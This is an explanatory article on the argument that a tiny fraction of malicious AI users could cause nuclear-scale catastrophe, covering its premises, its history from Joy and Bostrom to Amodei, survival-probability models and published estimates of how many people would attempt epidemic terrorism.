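# Catastrophic misuse of AI: the argument from a small fraction of harmful uses

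## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of AI to cause death or destruction on a very large scale. One argument for expecting it is based on the number of people who can use AI, and doesn't depend on which weapon they might choose. Companies offer capable AI models to the public, and nearly all of the many people who use them want help with their work or an answer to a question. But any very large population includes a few people who would like to kill as many others as they can, and on this view a lack of skill has been the main thing stopping them. If AI supplies the skill, and if a single successful attack can kill as many people as a nuclear weapon used on a city, then a tiny share of malicious users is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if almost everyone else means no harm.

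The reasoning is older than the present AI systems. Its earlier versions concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology and an imaginary bomb that anyone could build.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Access: many people get the AI, either through a company's service or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's supervision.
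2. Motive: a few of these people want mass death.
3. Ability: AI lets them achieve it.
4. Scale: one success, or the sum of several, is catastrophic.
5. Weak defence: nothing stops enough of them, whether police, public health services or safeguards (the measures by which an AI developer stops a model from helping with dangerous requests).

The conclusion is that, as long as all five hold, a catastrophe becomes likely sooner or later, although almost nobody wants one.

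Rejecting any one premise outright blocks the conclusion, but each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The argument would require very few attackers if a single attack could kill billions, but a great many if each attack could wreck only one district. The ability premise concerns uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success that AI gives over the tools they already had. The matching term for society as a whole is marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what existing tools, such as internet search, already allow.

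*Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), an AI Impacts wiki page by Katja Grace and two co-authors, gives a shorter version of the argument. It has three steps: some technology may give small groups extreme destructive power without giving other people the means of defence; some people would like to destroy humanity, or would risk doing so for other aims; and advanced AI may be such a technology or may produce one. The page also lists an obvious reply, that these steps raise the chance of disaster by an unknown amount. This is a good reply to premises about what "may" be possible. The five-premise form specifies quantities at each step (how many people, how much help, how many deaths), so evidence can count for or against it.

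People who disagree about this argument may disagree mainly about what AI would enable a malicious person to do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and 11 per cent about values. Across all topics, three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and existential risk is a wider subject than misuse, but the pattern fits this argument, since hardly anyone disputes that mass murder is bad.

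### Why the bomb is the yardstick

A nuclear bomb can destroy a city, but very few actors have ever had one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how history would have gone if the bomb had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Later work showed that a weapon needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that making either one takes great effort and a lot of money. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

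He then considers ways to contain the discovery, and each fails. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, university departments would close and their former members would wonder why, until some of them guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Confiscating glass and batteries would become politically possible once a few cities had been destroyed, but pieces of glass would remain lying around for a long time. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

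Nine states have nuclear weapons, and experts do not believe that any non-state group has ever had one. Bostrom gives treaties and anti-proliferation work part of the credit. But these efforts could focus on fissile material, which is scarce and which governments can guard. In his scenario, the materials are everywhere and only the knowledge is missing, and knowledge is much harder to control. The argument about AI uses the same contrast. Its premise is that expertise is the scarce ingredient in some kinds of mass killing, and that AI could make it plentiful.

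Nuclear-scale harm means harm comparable to or worse than that of a nuclear weapon used on a city, from roughly a hundred thousand deaths into the millions. The term covers harm of that size from any weapon, though most of the evidence concerns biology. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly puts the nuclear weapon of 1945 at the far end of a scale of how much harm one person can do. On that scale, one person could harm perhaps five people with a rock in the Stone Age and perhaps a hundred with a bomb a few hundred years ago. The nuclear example is a little misleading, since one person could drop that weapon but only a state could build it. The whole argument depends on whether individuals will become able to make weapons that destructive, as well as use them.

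*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack and calls this a "misleadingly simple analogy". The objection is fair as a point about timing, because an epidemic would unfold over weeks or months, but death tolls can still be compared. The two technologies also differ in who builds them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that firms produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. States developed the bomb in secret, whereas companies develop AI to sell it widely, so the access premise needs much less argument for AI than it would for any weapon.

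### From Joy to Amodei

The modern line of argument starts with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had helped to found the computer company Sun Microsystems and was then its chief scientist. Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, three technologies of the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons, he wrote, had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. He argued that the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so individuals and small groups could use them with knowledge alone. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

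Joy also gave an early reason for the scale premise. He pointed out that a bomb explodes once, while a self-replicating thing such as an engineered organism can multiply after its release, so the attacker's effort no longer limits the harm. He remarked in passing that the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy's fear about AI itself was that intelligent robots would replace humanity. He did not consider that software might teach a murderer biology.

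Bostrom circulated his paper as a working paper in 2018 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* the following year. What he added was a structure. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

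- States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance and no dependable way to solve coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

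Bostrom's point about policing is the argument's weak-defence premise, and his apocalyptic residual is its motive premise. He combines them with ability and scale in his definition of a type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that the case would qualify. A biological agent that took the same five people a year to make but killed billions from one release would qualify, because a single group anywhere would be enough. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the devastation comes from hundreds of bombers acting separately. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable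 world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson raised doubts at once in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg noted that an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar on an index of lethality, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. If Kelly and Sandberg are right, the argument predicts a break with the past rather than the continuation of a trend, so the ability premise in particular needs stronger evidence.

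Bostrom's main example of a dangerous field was synthetic biology. Others had already connected the worry to AI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, that AI might speed up the development of enormously powerful technologies and that these could reach terrorists. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, is the fullest early statement of the AI version. It argues that when many actors have a dangerous technology, "it only takes one individual" to cause great harm. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and assumes that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people. AI assistants could increase that number, and therefore the risk, by orders of magnitude.

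The argument depends heavily on the assumption that risk grows in proportion to the number of people. This holds only if the newcomers are as likely to be malicious as the original 30,000 and would succeed as often. A novice with an AI assistant might well fail more often than a trained virologist, in which case the risk would grow more slowly than the number of people.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disputes the other half of the assumption in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He quotes Joy at length and then suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined character and a great deal to lose, and such people seldom want to kill millions of strangers. A disturbed loner may want to but lacks the skill. People who have combined high ability with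 the wish to kill, such as Kaczynski or Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who appears to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, are so rare that they become famous. Amodei thinks AI would break this correlation by giving the loner the skills of a virologist.

If skilled people have tended not to be malicious, the past good behaviour of trained biologists is weak evidence of how a much larger and less selected group would behave with the same powers. The newcomers could include a higher share of malicious people than the experts do, in which case the risk could grow faster than the number of people with those powers. However, Amodei supports the correlation with character sketches and a few cases, and offers no statistics. He also runs a company that sells the technology and has an interest in how governments regulate it, which could bias his judgement in either direction. An attack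 may also require the discipline that the loner lacks. Amodei concedes this but argues that it is "very flimsy protection".

### Whose misuse, and a small fraction of what?

The argument concerns deliberate harm by individuals and small groups. States can misuse AI too, but the reasoning for them is different. Bostrom puts powerful actors in a separate class, type-2a, where the danger comes from incentives that would move ordinary leaders, such as the fear that an enemy will strike first. He points out that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear strike would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million such actors would choose to do it. A rare motive becomes dangerous only when many actors have the capability. Amodei similarly distinguishes misuse for destruction from misuse for seizing power, and he thinks the second is probably the greater worry.

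A further case is AI that does harm nobody asked for. Hendrycks and colleagues list "rogue AIs" separately from malicious use, and *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* defines misuse by the human decision behind it, including reckless deployment as well as intended harm. Some of the boundaries between these cases are unclear. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and members, so it was not a lone wolf (an individual or very small group acting without an organisation or a state). Yet Bostrom counts it among the groups that a type-1 technology would empower.

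Writers use the word "fraction" loosely. It can refer to uses, to users or to people capable of carrying out an attack, and these fractions can differ widely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 100 million people each send an AI model 1,000 requests a year, and that ten of them are planning mass murder and each send 500 requests to help with it. The harmful fraction of uses is one in 20 million, and the harmful fraction of users is one in ten million. Now suppose that the AI makes one million of the users capable of such an attack, including two of the ten planners. Those two are the people who matter, because they both intend an attack and could carry it out. The harmful fraction of capable people is one in 500,000.

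The sources apply the small fraction to different groups. Bostrom starts with the small chance that a randomly selected person would want to destroy a city, and then considers which of those people would also have the means. Hendrycks and colleagues count only capable people from the outset. Amodei describes a serious risk "added up across millions of people", who could be users or the general public. None of these choices is a problem by itself, but an estimate goes wrong when a writer measures the fraction in one group and multiplies it by the size of another, for example by applying the rate of violence in the general population to trained biologists. A developer that counts dangerous requests is measuring uses rather than people, and a hundred curious teenagers can make more such requests than one careful planner.

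The fraction also depends on the act. Bostrom compares people who would destroy a city with malicious hackers, whose motives may be similar, but accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer. A rate taken from cybercrime would therefore overstate the number of would-be mass killers.

### How large is "catastrophic"?

Thresholds for catastrophe vary widely. Bostrom sets his at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting more than a decade. By his comparison, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He set the threshold this high because he wanted to know what could justify drastic measures such as pervasive surveillance.

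*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 kinds of risk on a single scale. It uses a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds and could revise them after reading one another's reasons. The top level of the scale, "catastrophic", begins at one million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss, and also covers civilisation-scale damage to intangible goods such as democratic norms.

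| Term | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-scale harm (working definition) | From roughly 100,000 into the millions | No threshold |
| "Catastrophic" in Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |
| "Civilizational devastation" in Bostrom | At least 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today | World GDP down by more than 50% for more than a decade |

Measured in deaths, the two published thresholds differ by a factor of more than a thousand. An attack that killed 200,000 people would be nuclear-scale but fall short of both. A cyberattack that killed nobody and cost 150 billion dollars would be catastrophic only under Saeri and colleagues' definition, among those in the table. Saeri and colleagues warn that their own anchors may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on one kind of harm over others, so a probability of "catastrophic"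 harm from their study is not a probability of a million deaths. A higher threshold also requires a stronger scale premise. A single successful attack can reach nuclear scale, but reaching Bostrom's threshold would take either hundreds of destroyed cities or an agent that spreads across the world.

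## How does a tiny fraction become a large probability?

A rare event becomes likely when it has enough chances to happen. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack this year, at least one attack is more likely than not. This calculation assumes that each person succeeds or fails independently of the others.

### The chance of at least one success

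Let N be the number of actors who have the AI, whether individuals or groups, and let p be the chance that any one of them carries out a successful attack within a year. The access premise sets N. The premises about motive, ability and weak defence together set p, because an attacker has to want mass death, be able to cause it and get past whatever might stop them. The calculation has three steps:

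1. The probability that a given actor carries out no successful attack is 1 − p.
2. If the actors are independent, the probability that none of them succeeds is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N.
3. The probability of at least one success is the remainder, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a million actors and p at one in a million, (1 − p)^N is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent a year. If p is one in a billion, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. For small p, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−N × p), where e is about 2.718, so only N × p matters. This product is the average number of successes expected in a year. With a thousand actors and p at one in a thousand, the chance is also 63 per cent.

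| Expected successes a year (N × p) | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 | 63% | 99.995% |

The risk from a small harmful fraction therefore depends on how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe. With a one-in-a-billion chance per person per year, a success in any given year would be very unlikely if a million people had the means, but almost certain if all eight billion did.

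A large increase in N doesn't establish a large probability either. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts that criticises high estimates of existential risk, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on biotechnology. Ord says that, as the technology spreads, the pool of people who might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger. He is right about the direction, but the new risk also depends on how large the old one was. A pool a million times larger raises an annual risk of one in a billion to 0.1 per cent, while a pool only a thousand times larger raises an annual risk of one in 10,000 to nearly 10 per cent.

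Bostrom states the general rule in a note about scientists who might publish a dangerous secret. When many actors each have some independent probability of doing something, the probability that at least one of them does it approaches 1 as the number of actors grows. The rule describes a limit, and it assumes that p stays above some fixed level as N grows. But the world has a finite number of people, and those who gain access later may have a much lower p than those who had it first.

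### One attack or hundreds

The formula is enough only if one success is catastrophic by itself. Bostrom's case of the five-person team with a biological agent, which he calls "moderately easy bio-doom", is an example of this single-success form of the argument. He thinks such a technology would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, and notes in support that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

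In the cumulative form, each attack does limited damage but the total is catastrophic, as with the separate bombers in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. Bostrom points out that these bombers don't need to coordinate, whereas a single bomber would find it very hard to reach hundreds of cities without getting caught.

The cumulative form needs a far larger N × p than the single-success form. Suppose it takes the destruction of 200 cities in a year to devastate civilisation. The chance of reaching 200 is below one in a thousand if the expected number of attacks is 150, and above 99 per cent if it is 250. The chance rises this sharply because of the law of large numbers, by which the average over many independent trials settles close to its expected value. Bostrom appeals to this law for "easy nukes", where it fits. It doesn't help with the single-success form, because the expected number of successes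 there may be one or less, and whether an attack happens in a given year is largely a matter of luck.

The two forms are at opposite ends of Bostrom's trade-off between how easy a technology is to use and how destructive it is. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates the trade-off in terms of expected harm, which is the likelihood of an outcome multiplied by its severity. Expected harm is useful for comparing technologies, but it doesn't show how the deaths are distributed.

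If one technology leads to one attack a year on average, killing 10,000 people each time, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten million people, both cause 10,000 expected deaths a year. For the first to kill 100,000 people in a single year, there would have to be at least ten attacks that year, and the chance of that is about one in nine million. The second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing at least that many, which is roughly 9,000 times higher. Over ten years the first technology would probably kill about 100,000 people as well, but governments would have had years of smaller attacks to respond to, while the second might give no warning.

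### Sotos's model of how long a civilisation survives

The physician John Sotos (2018) turned the single-success form into a model of survival time in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations among so many stars. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already suggested that such civilisations destroy themselves when one individual designs a pathogen to kill everybody.

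The model has two quantities. E is the number of entities (individuals, groups or states) that control a means of ending civilisation, and P is the probability per year that any one of them uses it. The entities act independently, and the first use ends civilisation. The probability of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(E × y), which is the earlier formula with more years added. Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time, the point by which half of all such civilisations would have ended:

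median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P) years

The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded up. Sotos puts E at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how high biotechnology could push it, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found 585,004 articles by about 1.56 million named authors, of whom 179,765 had written five or more. His formulas give the following results if E is 179,765:

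| P (per entity per year) | Median survival | Time until a 5% chance of the end | Median survival if E grows by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 2.9 years | 29 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 years | 29 years | 110 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3,900 years | 290 years | 220 years |

In the second column, a hundredfold change in P changes survival a hundredfold. Nobody has measured P, so the values in the table are illustrations. Besides malice, Sotos counts folly, ineptitude and unsafe design among the reasons an entity might trigger a disaster, so only part of P applies to an argument about deliberate misuse.

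The weakest input is E. An author of five genetics papers may have analysed the data, recruited the patients or run the laboratory without doing experiments for years. An entity in Sotos's model needs far more ability than that. It must be able to make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation, and its attempt never fails. Sotos says that the number of people who engineer artificial organisms is "certainly far smaller" than his count of authors, and he presents the count as a reservoir of skill for some technique that nobody has yet described. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) assumes that only about a fifth of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus. If a fifth of Sotos's authors had the full capability, the 39 years would become about 190.

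Counting authors could also give too low a number, because it misses technicians, students and industrial scientists who don't publish. It also leaves out people who have never worked in a laboratory, and the AI argument is mainly about them. The count therefore measures the size of a research community, and the number of people who could carry out an attack with AI may be higher or lower.

Treating E as constant is a further simplification. In an unfinished 2018 draft, Shovelain and Turchin object that the number of capable actors grows as technology gets cheaper. With such growth, the exact value of P matters less than it seems to. If E doubles every two years, a P ten times lower delays a given level of risk by only six or seven years, because E grows tenfold in a little over three doublings. The last column of the table has a milder version of the same pattern. But E can't keep doubling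 for long, because it would soon equal the whole population.

Defence could reduce E again. With 179,765 entities and a P of one in ten million, a complete defence that arrived after ten years would limit the total risk to about 16 per cent. Sotos replies that new methods of attack might keep appearing, each needing its own defence, so that E never falls to zero. He accepts that this is speculative.

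### When everyone faces the same barrier

Independence is a less reasonable assumption for attackers than for people buying lottery tickets, where one person's numbers don't affect anyone else's. Attackers try to solve the same scientific problems, and many of them may use the same AI model with the same safeguards. A safeguard that works may therefore stop nearly all of them, but it may also fail against nearly all of them at once if someone publishes a way around it.

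Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the task is too hard for anyone with present tools, and a 10 per cent chance that it is feasible. If it is feasible, each of a million actors has a one-in-100,000 chance of success a year, which gives ten successes a year on average. Allowing for the 90 per cent chance that it is not feasible, the expected number is one a year, the same as in the simple case where each of a million actors has a one-in-a-million chance. But the chance of at least one success in a year is only 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in the simple case.

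Adding people or years doesn't raise the chance that someone overcomes a barrier of this kind. Even with a billion actors, the chance would stay at 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone fails. In the independent case, the chance of at least one success rises from 63 per cent after one year to 99.995 per cent after ten. With the shared barrier, it stays at 10 per cent unless better tools lower the barrier.

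Peaceful years are also stronger evidence when everyone faces the same barrier. If a million people had been in this position for a year and none had succeeded, the chance that the task was feasible would fall from 10 per cent to about one in 200,000. This inference holds only for the tools people had that year. A new AI model could change the barrier and make the earlier record much less relevant.

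A calculation about the Fermi paradox shows how much shared uncertainty can matter. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) imagine that the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine unknown factors. If the best guess for each factor is 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 cases of intelligent life, and the chance of finding none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But if each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21 per cent, although the average of each factor is still 0.1. This is because a few low factors are enough to make life rare at every star. Estimates of AI misuse also multiply a very large number of chances by several poorly known probabilities, so using only best guesses can produce false confidence that a catastrophe must happen.

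Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that there is a barrier that actors without great resources can't get past, however many of them try. He holds that one stage in developing a highly destructive biological agent is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the stages before it, and that AI doesn't make it easier. If he is right, p is practically zero for most of the people counted in N. But his multipliers come from a theoretical model rather than measurements because, as he says, empirical data are absent.

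Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an actor must pass every step in a chain, and weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The abstract reports that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. When fewer steps are necessary, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source of an attack.

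In an invented example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any one step, and one strong actor has a 90 per cent chance. If success takes six steps, the weak actors together average 0.01 successes and the strong actor averages 0.53. If it takes two steps, the weak actors average 100 and the strong actor 0.81. An AI model that removes steps could therefore very suddenly make the weak actors the greater danger. A model that helps only with the easier steps might leave the hardest as difficult as before, and the weak actors would remain mostly harmless.

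### Known differences and shared doubt

Sotos considers giving P a probability distribution instead of a single value. He says that any spread around the same mean would lower the chance of survival, which would make his single-value model a best case. This is true if the spread comes from known differences between actors, but false if it comes from uncertainty about a value they all share.

Two actors are enough to see why. In all three of the following cases, each actor's chance of success is 50 per cent on average:

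- Both actors have a 50 per cent chance, independently. The chance that neither succeeds is 25 per cent.
- One actor is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. The chance that neither succeeds is zero.
- Both will succeed or both will fail, and nobody knows which, but the odds are even. The chance that neither succeeds is 50 per cent.

The third case is an example of Jensen's inequality. The survival probability (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, which means its graph curves upwards. The average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average input. Averaging over uncertain values of a shared p therefore gives a higher chance of survival than using the mean of p. If the actors instead have known, different probabilities, the chance of survival is the product (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) and so on. For a given average p, this product is largest when all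 the probabilities are equal, so differences between actors reduce the chance of survival.

Shared doubt can change the probability of a success much more than known differences between actors can. With a million actors and one expected success a year, the probability stays at about 63 per cent even if half of the actors have twice the average p and the other half have none. Known differences matter only when a few individuals have a large p of their own, and even one person who is certain to succeed raises the figure only from 63 to 100 per cent. Sotos gives the example of such a person, who acquires the skills in order to end civilisation. Shared doubt can lower the figure almost to zero. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that all million actors would succeed, and otherwise none would, the expected number of successes would still be one, but the chance of any success would be one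 in a million.

A sceptic still cannot settle the question by picking a low value of p. Suppose that p is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in a million, one in ten million, one in 100 million or one in a billion, and that it is the same for all million actors. The middle value gives a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success a year, and the mean of the five values gives 89 per cent. The correct procedure is to calculate the chance for each value and then average the results, which gives 35 per cent.

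In the cumulative form, uncertainty about a shared barrier can make catastrophe more likely. In the earlier example, each attack kills 10,000 people, and ten in one year would reach nuclear scale. With independent actors and one expected success, the chance of ten or more successes was about one in nine million. With the shared barrier, there is a 10 per cent chance that the expected number of successes is ten, in which case the chance of ten or more is about 54 per cent. The overall chance is therefore about 5 per cent. The shared barrier makes it less likely that any attack succeeds, but if it fails, many could succeed together.

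### What changes after the first attack

Treating p as constant ignores how people react to events. Copycats would raise it. Bostrom notes that people become more likely to consider an act once it is a familiar option, and that the first nuclear attack would make such attacks a familiar option everywhere. If each attack inspired an average of 0.5 more attacks, the total would be twice the number of original attacks. With an average of 0.9, it would be ten times that number. With an average of one or more, the attacks would continue until something stopped them.

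Copycats matter most in the cumulative form of the argument. In the single-success form, the first successful attack is already the catastrophe, so copycats add to the danger only if they imitate failed or smaller attacks.

Crackdowns, by contrast, work to lower the probability. In the "easy nukes" story, after losing a few cities, governments use informants, constant digital monitoring, police raids on homes and on-the-spot execution of people found with forbidden materials. The response to the 2001 anthrax letters is a milder, real example. According to Bostrom, controlling access to dangerous pathogens has become more important since then, and American institutions must assess employees who will handle them. He adds that a bad actor can still look for a country with laxer rules.

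Shovelain and Turchin suggest that smaller catastrophes might come first and halt technological progress before larger ones become possible. They add that if the number of dangerous actors grew very quickly, many smaller catastrophes could happen at once and amount to a global one. Crackdowns can therefore limit cumulative catastrophe if governments have time to act between attacks, but they give no protection against a first attack that kills millions without warning.

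The people who gain access later may also differ from those who had it first. Suppose that the first thousand people with a dangerous capability include nearly everyone who had been seeking it, and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a successful attack in a year. Another 999,000 people then gain the capability through an easy AI tool, each with a one-in-100-million chance. Applying the early rate to all million people gives 100 expected successful attacks a year and near certainty of at least one. The correct expected number is 0.11, which gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one. Righetti similarly assumes that larger, less trained groups attempt attacks at lower rates. Amodei, however, suggests that skill and murderous intent seldom occur together. If so, the early rate would understate the risk from later users.

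## How many people would try?

Almost everyone agrees that very few people would try to kill on a nuclear scale. But estimates of how many would try differ by factors of a thousand or more, and the expected number of attacks changes in proportion. Righetti thinks that future researchers will have more trouble estimating how many would try than estimating the other numbers in his model of bioterrorism.

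### From human variety to a number

Bostrom supports the motive premise by arguing that human character and circumstances are so diverse that, for any given action, some small fraction of people would choose it, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating. He adds ideological hatred, delusion and mental illness to the motives in his "easy nukes" scenario, so no single motive has to be common.

His appeal to the law of large numbers in that scenario requires a "small but appreciable" chance that a randomly selected person would want to destroy a city. The argument depends on the size of that chance. At one in ten million, a world of eight billion people contains about 800 potential bombers, while at one in 100 billion it probably contains none. Human variety is a good reason to doubt that the fraction is exactly zero, but it doesn't establish how large the fraction is.

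The fraction also shrinks as the act becomes more laborious. Someone in a passing rage might use a bomb that took an afternoon to build, but few rages last for months. Righetti distinguishes between people who tell a survey that a pandemic would be a good thing, people who would press a button to start one, and people who would take real steps to create one. He counts only the last group, and only those who put in at least a month of serious effort within a year. His estimates cover individuals and very small groups who try to cause an epidemic with a virus:

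| Group | People with enough money to try | Attempts per million people per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory ("wet-lab") biology | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 to 3 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.3 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.3 |

For comparison, the United States has 50 to 80 homicides per million people a year, roughly 2,000 times the rate for STEM graduates.

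### Where the rates come from

Nobody has recorded enough attempts to measure these rates directly. Righetti therefore relies mainly on reference classes, which are sets of comparable events whose frequency is better known. His appendix works through about ten, including these:

| Comparison | Approximate frequency per person per year |
|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 1 in 3 million pilots |
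| Public mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 1 in 66 million adults |
| STEM graduates who sought biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | 1 in 100 million |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 1 in 400 million adults |
| Americans whose extreme beliefs might lead them to attempt an epidemic | 1 in 2 billion adults |

The middle row is the closest match. A University of Maryland database lists 13 cases in about 30 years in which individuals sought biological agents other than toxins. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Applied to all 13 cases, that share gives six or seven among about 21 million STEM graduates. Righetti accepts that fewer people would want a contagious agent, but he also thinks many plots are missing from the database, and he assumes the two errors roughly cancel.

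The last row starts from beliefs instead of events. Righetti estimates, from the size of online communities and the volume of internet searches, that about 450,000 Americans might endorse ideas whose extreme version could justify causing an epidemic. These include apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity and the most radical environmentalism. He then assumes that a few per cent of them hold the extreme version, that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of those act violently in a given year, and that 10 to 50 per cent of the violent ones would try to cause an epidemic. His middle estimate is one attempt every ten years among all American adults.

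The figures for how often people act on a belief come from research on terrorism and political violence. They support the doubters, because even people who approve of killing for a cause hardly ever do it. Among Americans who told pollsters that political murder could be justified, about one in 22,000 a year took part in a far-right attack or plot, and about one in 650,000 killed someone. These ratios are crude, because Righetti divides counts of attacks by opinion poll results, and some people don't answer polls seriously.

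The average of the appendix's two approaches is one attempt per billion people a year, with a 90 per cent interval from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The main table's rate for STEM graduates is 30 times higher, equivalent to one in 33 million, and falls outside that interval.

One cause may be an arithmetic error. In the main text, Righetti puts presidential assassination plots at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. His appendix gives one per 400 million, which is correct because there were 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years. His main estimate of 0.03 per million lies between the mistaken 0.1 and the 0.01 from the database of biological cases. With the correct figure, both comparisons would support an estimate of 0.01 or less. The main estimate also implies that epidemic terrorism among STEM graduates is twice as common as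 public mass shootings among American adults, although Righetti thinks it is probably more than ten times rarer.

However, the public record could be missing most attempts. Police forces in the United States have no general duty to report a foiled plot, and plotters who give up may never be noticed. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison. The public record shows about eight American incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If attempts at epidemic terrorism were hidden to the same degree, the higher rate could be right.

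Righetti also drew on a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). It asked what proportion of people with and without expertise would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon in order to kill more than 10,000 people. The answers imply about one in 100,000 of those with expertise and one in ten million of those without. Righetti treats these as upper limits because some answers were absurdly high, including two that implied one person in a thousand.

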